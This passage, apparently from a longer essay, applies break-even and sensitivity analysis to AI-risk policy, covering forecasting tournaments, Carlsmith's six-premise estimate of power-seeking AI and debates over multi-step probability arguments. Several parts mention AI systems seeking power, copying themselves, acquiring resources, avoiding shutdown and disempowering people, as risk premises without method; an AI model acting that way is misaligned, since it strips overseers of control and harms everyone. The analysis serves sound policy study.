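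The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman (1976) thought people were answering two questions at once: what a bullet should achieve, which is a matter of policy, and what a given bullet does to a body, which is a matter of ballistics. In their view, the politicians were making ballistics judgments, and making them poorly, while the ballistics experts were making policy judgments. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Hammond's applied work drew attention to the separation of facts from values, among other issues.

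*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how researchers approached the question of which bullet the police should use. They asked policymakers what mattered and arrived at three criteria: the chance that someone hit in the torso couldn't return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each criterion, without having to say which one the police should use.

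The ratings showed that stopping power depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and harm to bystanders both depended mostly on how deeply the bullet penetrated. A bullet could therefore do well on all three criteria. Both sides had misunderstood the choice, arguing as though a bullet that stopped people better must also be more lethal.

The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the criteria, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The bullet that scored highest had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure people seriously or endanger bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point bullet the police chief had recommended. The City Council and all the other parties accepted it.

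The chosen bullet dominated the old one, so the weights mattered only in choosing among the best bullets. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were undominated, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. Equal weights also favored the critics of the hollow-point bullet, because injury and harm to bystanders rose and fell together, so two thirds of the weight went to much the same thing.

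Dawes gives a more general reason why exact weights often matter little. Take two unrelated criteria, *X* and *Y*, measured on the same scale. One person gives *Y* twice as much weight as *X*, and another does the reverse. Their total scores still have a correlation of 0.80, so they will rank most options similarly. In general the correlation is

(4 + 5*r*) ÷ (5 + 4*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between the criteria. If good options on one criterion tend to be good on the other, with *r* = 0.5, the two people's totals have a correlation of 0.93. If good options on one tend to be bad on the other, with *r* = −0.5, it is only 0.5. Restrictions on AI may resemble the last case, since the measures that reduce the danger most often also cost the most.

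The Denver dispute was unusually easy to settle for other reasons too. People can test bullets repeatedly by firing them into a test material, but nobody can run a trial of human extinction. The two sides also shared their main aims, since the police didn't want to injure bystanders and their critics didn't want officers to be shot. And a better bullet was available than the two they had been arguing about. This last advantage might also exist in AI policy, where people debating whether to pause may overlook cheaper measures that both sides would prefer to either option.

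### What it is worth to find out

People on opposite sides of a break-even value may want more research before they decide. The expected gain from learning something before deciding is called the value of information. In the earlier example, a pause means a loss of 5 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100. Without further research, someone who puts the risk at 8% pauses and accepts the loss of 5.

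Suppose a study will move that belief to 13% or to 3%, with equal chances. At 13% the person pauses, at a cost of 5. At 3% they go ahead, at an expected cost of 3. The average is 4, so the study is worth 1 unit. Another study will move the belief to 10% or 6%. Both are above 5%, so the person will pause whatever the result, and the study is worth nothing for this decision. In general,

value of information = chance that the decision changes × average saving when it does.

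For the first study, that is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the downsides of the research, including the danger of waiting for it, add up to more than 1 unit, the person should pause without it.

The first study is worth nothing to the people at 40% and 1%. To move someone from 8% to 13%, the worrying result has to be about 1.7 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. To move them to 3%, the reassuring result has to be about 2.8 times as likely if the danger isn't real as if it is. The same results would move a person at 40% to 53% or 19%, and a person at 1% to 1.7% or 0.4%. Either way, the person at 40% would still pause and the person at 1% would still go ahead.

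The study could also end an agreement. Before it, the people at 8% and 40% both wanted to pause. A reassuring result would move them to 3% and 19%, and only the person at 19% would still want to pause. They would disagree about what to do even though they interpreted the evidence in the same way, and the person who started at 8% would now agree with the person at 1%.

Better research would be valuable to everyone. If a study could show for certain whether a catastrophe was coming, people would pause only when they needed to. The person who puts the probability at 8% would then have an 8% chance of losing 5 by pausing. Their expected loss would fall from 5 to 0.4, so the study would be worth 4.6 to them.

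| Present belief | Cost of the best choice now | Expected cost with certain knowledge | Value of certain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 8% | 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The value is highest at the break-even probability, where the person has most trouble choosing.

Gan compares two kinds of knowledge in the compute model, where a regulator has to commit to a plan before knowing how safety research works. In the version where customers can use all the freed compute, the chosen plan leaves the chance of catastrophe 5.90 percentage points higher than a fully informed plan would in the worst of 13 cases.

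Learning whether safety research also makes AI more capable would cut that worst-case loss to zero, but learning whether safety research is weak would leave the loss at 5.90. The strength of safety research seems to matter so little because weak research makes all the feasible plans worse without doing much to change which is best. A side effect on capability changes which plans are feasible. If safety work also speeds up progress, customers lose less service, and a regulator who knew this could use the difference for more safety work. Gan's exercise considers the worst case instead of the average, and assumes that the knowledge is free and perfectly accurate.

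### Looking for a question that would move both sides

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit, teaches a way of arguing called double crux. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their conclusion. Two people who disagree look for a claim that is a crux for both of them, and then investigate that claim instead of the original question.

A break-even value shows how informative a question has to be to settle a disagreement. If one person puts the probability of a danger at 1%, another puts it at 8%, and the break-even probability is 5%, they need a question to which "yes" would raise the first person above 5% and "no" would bring the second below it. The "yes" must be at least 5.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and the "no" at least 1.7 times as likely if the danger isn't real as if it is.

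Suppose a test gives a warning in 60% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. A warning raises the two people's estimates of the probability of danger to 5.7% and 34%, and they both pause. No warning lowers the estimates to 0.4% and 3.7%, and they both go ahead. They can agree in advance to follow the result, even if they never agree on the probability. But they must agree on the 60% and the 10%. If the sceptic thinks the test gives false alarms in 30% of safe cases, a warning will raise the sceptic's estimate to only 2%.

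The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions like this for AI risk. Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after its tournament, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants. The "concerned" participants were all specialists, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Both groups discussed their reasons and proposed questions that would be answered by 2030. They then forecast how each answer would change their view of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

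The concerned group's median probability fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find evidence by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about 1 percentage point. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would close the gap completely.

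A change of 1 point would leave the groups on opposite sides of most of the break-even values that separate them now. If the break-even value is 5%, a question is certain to put both groups on the same side only if a "yes" is at least 44 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, and a "no" is at least 4.8 times as likely when it isn't coming as when it is. To meet both conditions, the answer would have to be "yes" in at least 79% of the cases where AI later causes a catastrophe and in fewer than 2% of the others. It is hard to think of an event before 2030 so closely tied to what happens by 2100.

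The institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other's arguments. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of their disagreement. More of it came from different longer-run expectations, and from general views about how fast the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that even some sceptics think there is a real chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. For a wider set of bad outcomes over that period, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. If the break-even probability of those outcomes for building lasting institutions to control AI were 10%,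 both medians would exceed it, and the two groups would agree on the decision.

The sceptic and the worried person may also agree about cheap measures now. Spending 0.1% of GDP a year on safety for 20 years breaks even if it removes 0.018 percentage points of risk, by the earlier calculation using the value of a statistical life. The sceptic, who puts the risk at 0.12%, should support the spending if it would remove 15% of that risk. The worried person, who puts it at 20%, should support the spending if it would remove about a thousandth. A 15% reduction is a lot to expect from a small programme, but the two would then be arguing about what safety research can achieve.

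### Conditional trees

The institute also tested conditional trees as a way to produce better questions. A tree starts with the final question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. An interviewer asks an expert which earlier event would most change their answer, adds that event as a branch, then supposes it has happened and asks what would matter next.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters in this way, and turned the results into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of extinction given each possible answer. On average, the questions that would be answered in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the exact ratio is uncertain because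 there were only eight forecasters. If the popular questions were barely informative, the 2030 questions may still be only slightly informative.

The institute's "value of information" measures how far an answer is expected to move someone's belief, not whether it changes a decision. The study that moves a person from 8% to either 10% or 6% has a positive value on this measure, but no value to someone deciding on a pause with a break-even probability of 5%. When an answer wouldn't change the belief at all, the value is zero in both senses. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the code and data behind the collaboration, includes such a case, in which a person at 3% would stay at 3% either way and the value is zero.

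Someone who wants to settle a policy dispute could generate questions with conditional trees, then keep only those where at least one answer would move somebody across the break-even value. A question that would move a sceptic from 0.1% to 0.5% could be the best on the list if the break-even value were 0.3%. With a break-even value of 5%, the same question would be useless for the decision, even if it were among the most informative available.

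In August 2024, the institute opened its best questions to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters could estimate the chance that AI reduces the human population below 5,000 before 2100 and the chance of each of four shorter-term events, then say how each event would change their first estimate. Two of the events were AI taking administrative power away from people before 2030, and revenue from deep learning, the technology behind modern AI, doubling every two years from 2023 to 2030. The other two, both with a deadline of 2050, were the shutdown of an AI system because it sought power, and an AI catastrophe followed by an inadequate response.

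Good questions may still fail to connect the views of two people who think about the problem in different terms. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum post, discusses this limit of the institute's approach. One person may think everything depends on how quickly AI improves itself, while another thinks mostly about how governments react to accidents. Each can give a probability for the other's favourite question without thinking the question is important. The post suggests that people borrow each other's whole model, put in their own probabilities and see what result they get.

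In the pause example, a sceptic might use a worried person's chain of three steps: AI becomes far more capable than people, it acquires harmful goals, and nobody stops it. The worried person might give these steps probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50%, for a total of 20%, while the sceptic gives them 50%, 10% and 20%, for a total of 1%. The sceptic would reach the 5% threshold by raising the chance of harmful goals to 50%, the worried person's figure. Raising the first step to 100% would bring the total to only 2%, and the third step would have to be certain for the total to reach 5%.

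The sceptic would reach 5% only if they were certain that nobody could stop such an AI, and even then they would be exactly undecided. The two should therefore discuss whether AI is likely to acquire harmful goals.

### Do people change their minds?

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scientists who had worked with their opponents whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. One said the work had shown when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did. A break-even value offers something similar, because it replaces the claim that one side is right with the conditions under which each would be. But the scientists were describing their own open-mindedness, and those who agree to work with an opponent are probably more willing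 than most to reconsider.

Neither this survey nor the Forecasting Research Institute's two projects compared people who had seen a break-even value with people who hadn't, so they don't show whether seeing one makes a difference. Researchers could test this by asking people for their p(doom) and their view of a particular pause, showing half of them the costs and the break-even probability, and then asking everyone both questions again. If they recorded only p(doom), they would miss the change in people who stayed at 8% and 40% but came to support the same pause.

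## Errors from changing one input at a time

Break-even analysis changes one input at a time, which can make a conclusion look harder to reverse than it is. The earlier sceptic, who gave three steps towards an AI catastrophe probabilities of 50%, 10% and 20%, could reach a 5% threshold by raising only the chance of harmful goals, from 10% to 50%. But raising all three probabilities, to about 86%, 17% and 34%, would also reach the threshold, and the chance of harmful goals would rise by only 7 points.

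### Six premises and a total of 5%

The best-known AI risk estimate built from steps like these comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written when he worked for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over people. Each of his six premises assumes that the earlier ones are true, so he could multiply them:

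65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 5.1%.

Carlsmith raised his total from 5% to more than 10% in May 2022, but the earlier figure makes a good example. Suppose someone supports a safety programme as long as the risk is at least 1%. How wrong would Carlsmith's premises have to be before that person should stop supporting it?

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Value that gives 1% if only this premise changes | Values that give 1% if all six change |
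|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 13% | 49% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 16% | 61% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 8% | 30% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 8% | 30% |
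| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 18% | 72% |

The third column is ordinary break-even analysis. The total breaks even at 1 ÷ 5.14 of its size, so a premise at 40% would have to fall to 40% ÷ 5.14, or about 8%. Someone who sees only this column may think the case for the programme is very secure, because a critic would have to argue that one of the premises is wildly wrong.

In the last column, all six premises fall by the same proportion. Each must be multiplied by the sixth root of 1 ÷ 5.14, which is 0.76, so each loses about a quarter of its value. Few people could say with confidence that the chance of strong incentives is 80% rather than 61%, or that the chance of total disempowerment is 40% rather than 30%. The conclusion looks secure when one premise changes but is fragile when all six do, and a critic who is generally more optimistic than Carlsmith about AI will want to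 lower all six.

The same thing happens in the other direction. Raising one premise can bring the total to 10% only if that premise starts at 40%, and it would have to rise to 78%. Making one of the 65% premises certain brings the total to only 7.9%. But the total reaches 10% if the last premise is certain and each of the others rises by about an eighth of its value. Anyone who thinks that events since 2021 have made the first two premises true also gets about 10%, from the remaining four.

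When Carlsmith used low estimates for all the premises, the total risk came to about 1%, and with high estimates it was about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, so a donor whose break-even point was a 3% risk would have got different answers from him on different days.

### Premises that stand or fall together

Suppose a disaster needs two things to happen, each has a 50% chance, and a precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is at least 30%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%, and the precaution isn't worth taking. If they stand or fall together, the chance is 50%, and it is. Nobody has changed either of the 50% figures. In general,

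chance of both = chance of the first × chance of the second if the first happens.

The break-even value for the second factor is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. Two people who agree on both 50% figures should therefore discuss whether the first event would raise the chance of the second to at least 60%.

Carlsmith's premises are already conditional in this way, so multiplying their probabilities is correct, but the numbers are hard to choose. Suppose there are six steps, and the world is equally likely to be hard or easy. In the hard world each step has a 70% chance, perhaps because safety is difficult and governments are incompetent, and in the easy world each has a 30% chance. Before anything happens, each step has a 50% chance. If the first step happens, the world is probably the hard one, and the chance of the second rises to 58%. If each step keeps happening, the chances of the remaining four are 64%,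 67%, 69% and 69%. Multiplying all six gives 5.9%. Someone who doesn't update on the earlier steps will give each step a 50% chance and get 1.6%.

### Do multi-step arguments push estimates down?

In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and put Trump's chance of passing all six at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the chance on prediction markets was 74%. Trump won the nomination, but that alone is weak evidence that Silver was wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it suggests that Silver hadn't asked what he would believe about Trump's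 chances once Trump had passed four stages.

According to Yudkowsky, people also forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome, and they tend to choose middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make anything look unlikely. He recommended never reasoning this way.

He also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, added that he had wanted cryonics to work and had set his threshold before building the model. He thinks listing steps is useful for large, uncertain questions because it makes people notice how much has to go right.

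Nate Soares applied Yudkowsky's criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that when people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answer drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the steps of a three-step version, which multiply to 77%. He got 69% for the six-step version, and took the difference as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

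Soares's most useful test is to restate the argument in terms of what survival requires, instead of what catastrophe requires. Suppose survival needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, and a cautious person gives these 50%, 75% and 60%. Survival then has a 22.5% chance, and catastrophe 77.5%. Soares used these numbers, which weren't his real estimates, to show that the same modest style of guessing gives a low risk when catastrophe is assumed to need many steps and a high risk when survival is.

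Carlsmith answered that some claims do need many things to be true. For example, breaking a prediction into parts is the right way to see that you are very unlikely to be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after winning the lottery. An argument should use as many steps as the claim contains, and if a common cause links several premises, that cause should be a separate premise. He thought nearly any AI takeover scenario requires the steps in his argument. The survival version works only if all three conditions are necessary, and people might survive without 20 years to prepare.

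Carlsmith's report had already listed these possible biases. In its appendix, he reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still gets about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also partly agreed with Soares about correlation between the premises. An AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to go further, and Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising the fifth premise to allow for this. Raising its probability from 40% to 80% would double his total.

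The dispute continued after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. He knew about the fallacy and said he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying this doesn't guarantee that he had actually done it.

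The blogger gave ordinary training a 70% chance of making AI safe, better methods a 70% chance if that failed, and a shutdown after a near miss a 60% chance if both failed. But if ordinary training fails, that suggests the problem is hard, which is a reason to lower the other two chances. Cutting them to 40% each raises the total risk from 2.6% to 7.8%.

Harms also gave an example in which many stages push the risk up, so the bias isn't always towards reassurance. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for any one year, ends up with a 63% chance of extinction.

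Carlsmith seems right that multiplying the probabilities of steps is a sound method, and Soares seems right that people often do it badly. A forecaster can check for the problem by estimating the overall probability of catastrophe with three steps and again with six, and by listing what survival requires as well as what catastrophe requires. If the resulting estimates differ from each other by more than the forecast differs from the break-even value, the forecast isn't yet good enough to settle the decision.

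### How little one-at-a-time changes explore

People who build models in other fields have the same problem. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to argue against changing one input at a time. If each of three inputs can range from its lowest plausible value to its highest, the possible combinations form a cube, with the analyst's best estimates at the center. Moving one input to its extreme reaches the middle of a face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme together.

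All the points the analyst tests lie within a sphere that just touches the cube's faces. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half of the cube, but its share shrinks quickly as more inputs are added.

| Number of inputs | Share of all combinations inside the sphere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

With ten inputs, changing one at a time leaves at least 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, because every combination tested lies inside a sphere that fills only about 0.25% of the input space. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) point out in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that the explored share is even smaller, because the analyst tests only a few lines inside the sphere.

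The conclusion may still hold in the 99.75% of input combinations that the analyst hasn't examined. If a model adds its inputs, the effect of changing several is the sum of the separate effects, so one-at-a-time tests are enough. Carlsmith's model multiplies its inputs, which is almost as simple. Halving the probabilities of two premises always quarters the total, so a careful reader can work out the combined effect from the separate ones.

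In other models, the output changes sharply only when several inputs change together. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that explodes only at particular combinations of inputs. Backup safeguards are similar. Suppose an AI system has two independent safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing when someone tries to misuse it, and either is enough to stop the misuse. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.01%. If one safeguard is useless, the chance rises to 1%, and if both are useless, it is 100%. An operator who would withdraw the system if the chance reached 5% could test the removal of each safeguard separately and conclude that neither matters much.

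The practice is nevertheless common. UABDivulga reports that apparently 96 of every 100 sensitivity analyses published in 2014 failed to vary the inputs together. In the published version of Saltelli's review (2019), which covers highly cited papers, the figure is 42%. Saltelli and colleagues offer several explanations. When only one input changes, the analyst knows what caused the change in the result. Models are also more likely to crash when many inputs change. Finally, varying the inputs together may give a wide range of results, showing for example that a policy might produce large gains or large losses, and the person who paid for the analysis may not want to hear that.

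### Plotting and simulating several inputs

With two uncertain inputs, an analyst can plot every combination of values at which the decision changes. Suppose people accept Carlsmith's probabilities for four of his six premises but disagree about the two he put at 40%. The total probability is 1% whenever the product of those two is 3.1%.

| Chance that safe AI is much harder to build | Break-even chance that AI disempowers nearly everyone |
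|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 40% | 8% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 62% |
| under 3.1% | none |

Each person can see which side of the break-even line their own pair of estimates falls on. Someone with estimates of 20% and 20% supports the programme, and someone with 10% and 20% doesn't. The distance from the line also shows how far both estimates would have to move together to cross it.

Nobody can draw a break-even boundary for six inputs, but a computer can vary them all at once and count how often the conclusion reverses. As a simplified example, suppose each of Carlsmith's six premises has a 10% chance of being twice as high as it should be. Halving one premise lowers the total to 2.6%, halving two lowers it to 1.3%, and halving three lowers it to 0.6%, which is below the 1% threshold. Three or more errors occur together only 1.6% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the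 time if a single misunderstanding causes all six. The simulation therefore requires an assumption about how errors are linked, as well as a range for each input.

Jones (2025) used a simulation to study how much to spend on AI safety. In a rough version of his model, where the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety. That return is proportional to the risk, the removable share and the effectiveness of the spending. Any one of these alone would have to fall by two thirds to bring the first dollar down to break-even. If all three fell together, a drop of 31% in each would be enough.

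Jones then ran the full model ten million times, varying the risk from 0% to 2%, the share of it that can be removed from 0% to 100%, the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million, the period of danger from 5 to 20 years, and the effectiveness of spending. The best budget averaged 8% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs, so the conclusion that a country should spend that much fails in about a third of them. The 65% figure is more informative than the statement that most cases support the spending, but it depends on the assumptions Jones chose to include, so it isn't the probability that the spending is worthwhile. Someone who thinks the risk could be 10%, or that it can't exceed 0.5%, would choose a different range and get a different percentage.

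The result also depends on how the inputs are related, even if their ranges stay the same. In the rough version, suppose the risk is either 0.5% or 1.5% and the effectiveness is either 0.4 or 1.6 times Jones's central figure. The first dollar then returns $0.60, $1.80, $2.40 or $7.20. If the two inputs are unrelated, the spending fails to break even in one case out of four. If the risk is high exactly when effectiveness is low, only the two middle returns are possible, so the spending never fails. If risk and effectiveness rise together, it fails half the time.

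A Bayesian network can record such links in a diagram where the probability of each event depends on the events that directly cause it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and colleagues (2026), proposes using these networks to set limits on AI's role in cyberattacks, with phishing as the case study. AI can make fraudulent messages more convincing and can also choose better targets. Suppose an AI model has an even chance of being highly capable. If it is, it has a 90% chance of doing each of these, and if it isn't, a 10% chance. Each then has a 50% chance overall, and the chance of both is 41%. A regulator who multiplied the two 50% figures would get 25% and wrongly conclude that the risk was below a 30% threshold.

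### Searching for the combinations that reverse a decision

When people can't agree on the ranges of the inputs or the links between them, they can leave out the probabilities and look for the combinations of inputs in which a policy fails. Researchers at RAND developed this approach, called robust decision making, in the early 2000s. The analyst tests a proposed policy against a very large number of combinations and looks for a simple description of the ones in which it does badly. People then judge whether those conditions are plausible, and change the policy to cope with them if they can.

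Suppose the earlier safety rule costs $1 billion, $2 billion or $5 billion, the accident would do $50 billion, $100 billion or $500 billion of damage, and the rule lowers the chance of the accident by 3, 6 or 9 percentage points. With all three inputs at their middle values, the rule needs a reduction of 2 points to break even and achieves 6. Its benefits still cover its cost if any one input takes its worst value. But the rule fails to break even in 5 of the 27 combinations, all of which have at least two inputs at their worst values. Four of the failures involve an accident that does $50 billion of damage, and four involve a cost of $5 billion.

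The designers of the rule can use the combinations in which it fails to decide what to change. If they add a clause that suspends the rule when its cost exceeds $3 billion, only one failure remains, in which the rule costs $2 billion, the accident would do $50 billion of damage and the rule reduces the accident's probability by 3 percentage points. The clause makes the rule safer to adopt, and the designers don't have to agree on how likely any combination is. But it would also suspend the rule in five combinations where the benefit justified a cost of $5 billion.

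*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, does something similar for donors. It finds that plans that work in a wide variety of possible worlds involve spending faster than donors do now. For each of nine cases, it also compares the best plan with spending at a steady rate. The best plan is 38% better if safety is easy and advanced AI is likely around 2030, but less than 2% better if safety is hard and AI is likely around 2050. Because each plan is fitted to its own case, these comparisons don't show that a single plan would do well in all nine. The center ran a separate simulation to test that.

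### A missing option and a second reversal

Varying every input together doesn't help if the model has the wrong structure. A common fault is to compare only two options when there are more. In arguments about launching advanced AI, people often leave out delay and partial measures.

Suppose a company can either release a new model to everyone or withhold it. Withholding it forgoes 20 units of benefit, and a full release does 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous. The break-even probability of danger is 20%, so two people who put the probability at 10% and 40% will disagree about what to do. Now add a limited release to vetted users, which forgoes 5 units of benefit and does 30 units of harm if the model is dangerous. This option is better than a full release when the probability of danger is above about 7%, and better than withholding the model when it is below 50%, so both people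 should choose it.

At 20%, where the original options each have a loss of 20 units, the limited release has a loss of 11. The old break-even value is still arithmetically correct, but the best decision no longer changes there. Even a thorough simulation of the two-option model would not have revealed this.

Analysts can also go wrong by assuming there is only one break-even value. Usually, if a precaution is worth taking at one level of risk, it is worth taking at every higher level. That fails when a higher risk also suggests that the precaution will be less effective. A higher risk of catastrophe gives safety research more to prevent, but if the risk is high because the problem is nearly impossible to solve, the research achieves less.

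Suppose a programme must lower the risk by 4 percentage points to be worth its cost, and the share of the risk it removes equals a quarter of the chance that things would have gone well without it.

| Risk without the programme | Share removed | Fall in risk | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% | 2.25 points | no |
| 20% | 20% | 4 points | break-even |
| 50% | 12.5% | 6.25 points | yes |
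| 80% | 5% | 4 points | break-even |
| 90% | 2.5% | 2.25 points | no |

An analyst who starts at a low risk and stops at the first break-even value, 20%, will report that everyone above it should support the programme. This misses a second, higher break-even value, above which people should oppose the programme again. Someone who puts the risk at 90% should oppose it for the same practical reason as someone at 10%, while someone at 50% should support it.

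The result of Bostrom's launch model can also reverse twice as the pace of safety research increases, because the best wait is longest at a moderate pace. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's results, the best plan's advantage over steady spending rises and then falls as safety gets harder. With advanced AI likely around 2030, the advantage is 38% if safety is easy, 39% if it is moderately difficult and 12% if it is hard. Getting the same result at both extremes therefore doesn't guarantee it in between, so an analyst has to calculate the result across the whole range to find every point where it changes.

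## Very large stakes, vague probabilities and contested values

The break-even fall in probability is the cost divided by the possible loss. If the possible loss is enormous, the break-even fall can be so close to zero that nobody can tell whether the actual fall is larger or smaller.

If each life is valued at $10 million, a $1 billion measure costs as much as 100 lives are worth.

| Lives at stake | Fall in probability needed to break even |
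|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion (everyone alive) | 1 in 80 million |
| 10 quadrillion (10 billion people a century for 100 million years) | 1 in 100 trillion |

A chance of 1 in 80 million is smaller than the chance of tossing 26 heads in a row, and 1 in 100 trillion is smaller than the chance of tossing 46.

With 10 quadrillion lives at stake, almost any spending passes a break-even test. A $1 billion safety institute passes, but so does $1 billion for school chess clubs, if there is a 1 in 100 trillion chance that a child who learns to think ahead there will one day prevent a catastrophe. Even a $1 billion subsidy to the most careless AI company passes, if there is the same chance that an accident there would scare other companies into being more careful. The subsidy might also cause the catastrophe, and a proper calculation would subtract the probability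 of that. But the analyst would then have to know the difference between two guessed probabilities to within 1 in 100 trillion.

### The case for accepting such conclusions

Some philosophers think we should accept conclusions of this kind. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines a donor choosing where to give $2,000. One charity is certain to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. The research has the higher expected value for any chance above zero.

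Wilkinson calls such verdicts fanatical. He defines fanaticism as the view that, however large a certain benefit is and however small the probability of winning a gamble, some finite prize would make the gamble better. He admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The trade looks good, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises a number of years written as 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but it has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

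Anyone who thinks that every trade is an improvement, and that a series of improvements must end in something better than it started with, has to prefer the last ticket to the first. To avoid that, they must either give up the principle about series, which philosophers call transitivity, or refuse one of the trades. Refusing a trade means accepting that a tiny fall in the probability of a prize can outweigh any increase in its size, a view Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

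Timidity can conflict with a series of choices that each seem clearly right. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and a timid person says that no number of lives would make up for lowering that chance to 9.9%. Suppose also that the machine can be improved in steps. After the first step, it saves 10,000 people in 99% of the cases where it works, and 999 in the other 1%. After the second, it saves 100,000 people in the 99% of cases and 998 in the 1%. Each step seems clearly worth taking, because it multiplies the lives saved by ten in almost every case where the machine works and loses only one life in the rest. But after 1,000 steps, the machine saves nobody in the 1% of cases. It then has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, which the timid person said could not make up for the lower chance.

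### Attempts to avoid them

Bradley Monton, another philosopher, argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. According to Wilkinson, part of Monton's case is that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long run of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win bets with tiny chances.

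Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of very many people, so long shots benefit the world overall even if they don't succeed for each person who takes one. This argument holds only when the bets are independent. If 10,000 donors each back a different project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, about ten projects will succeed, and at least one almost certainly will. If they all back the same project, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them achieves anything. Bets on whether AI destroys humanity this century are much more like the second case.

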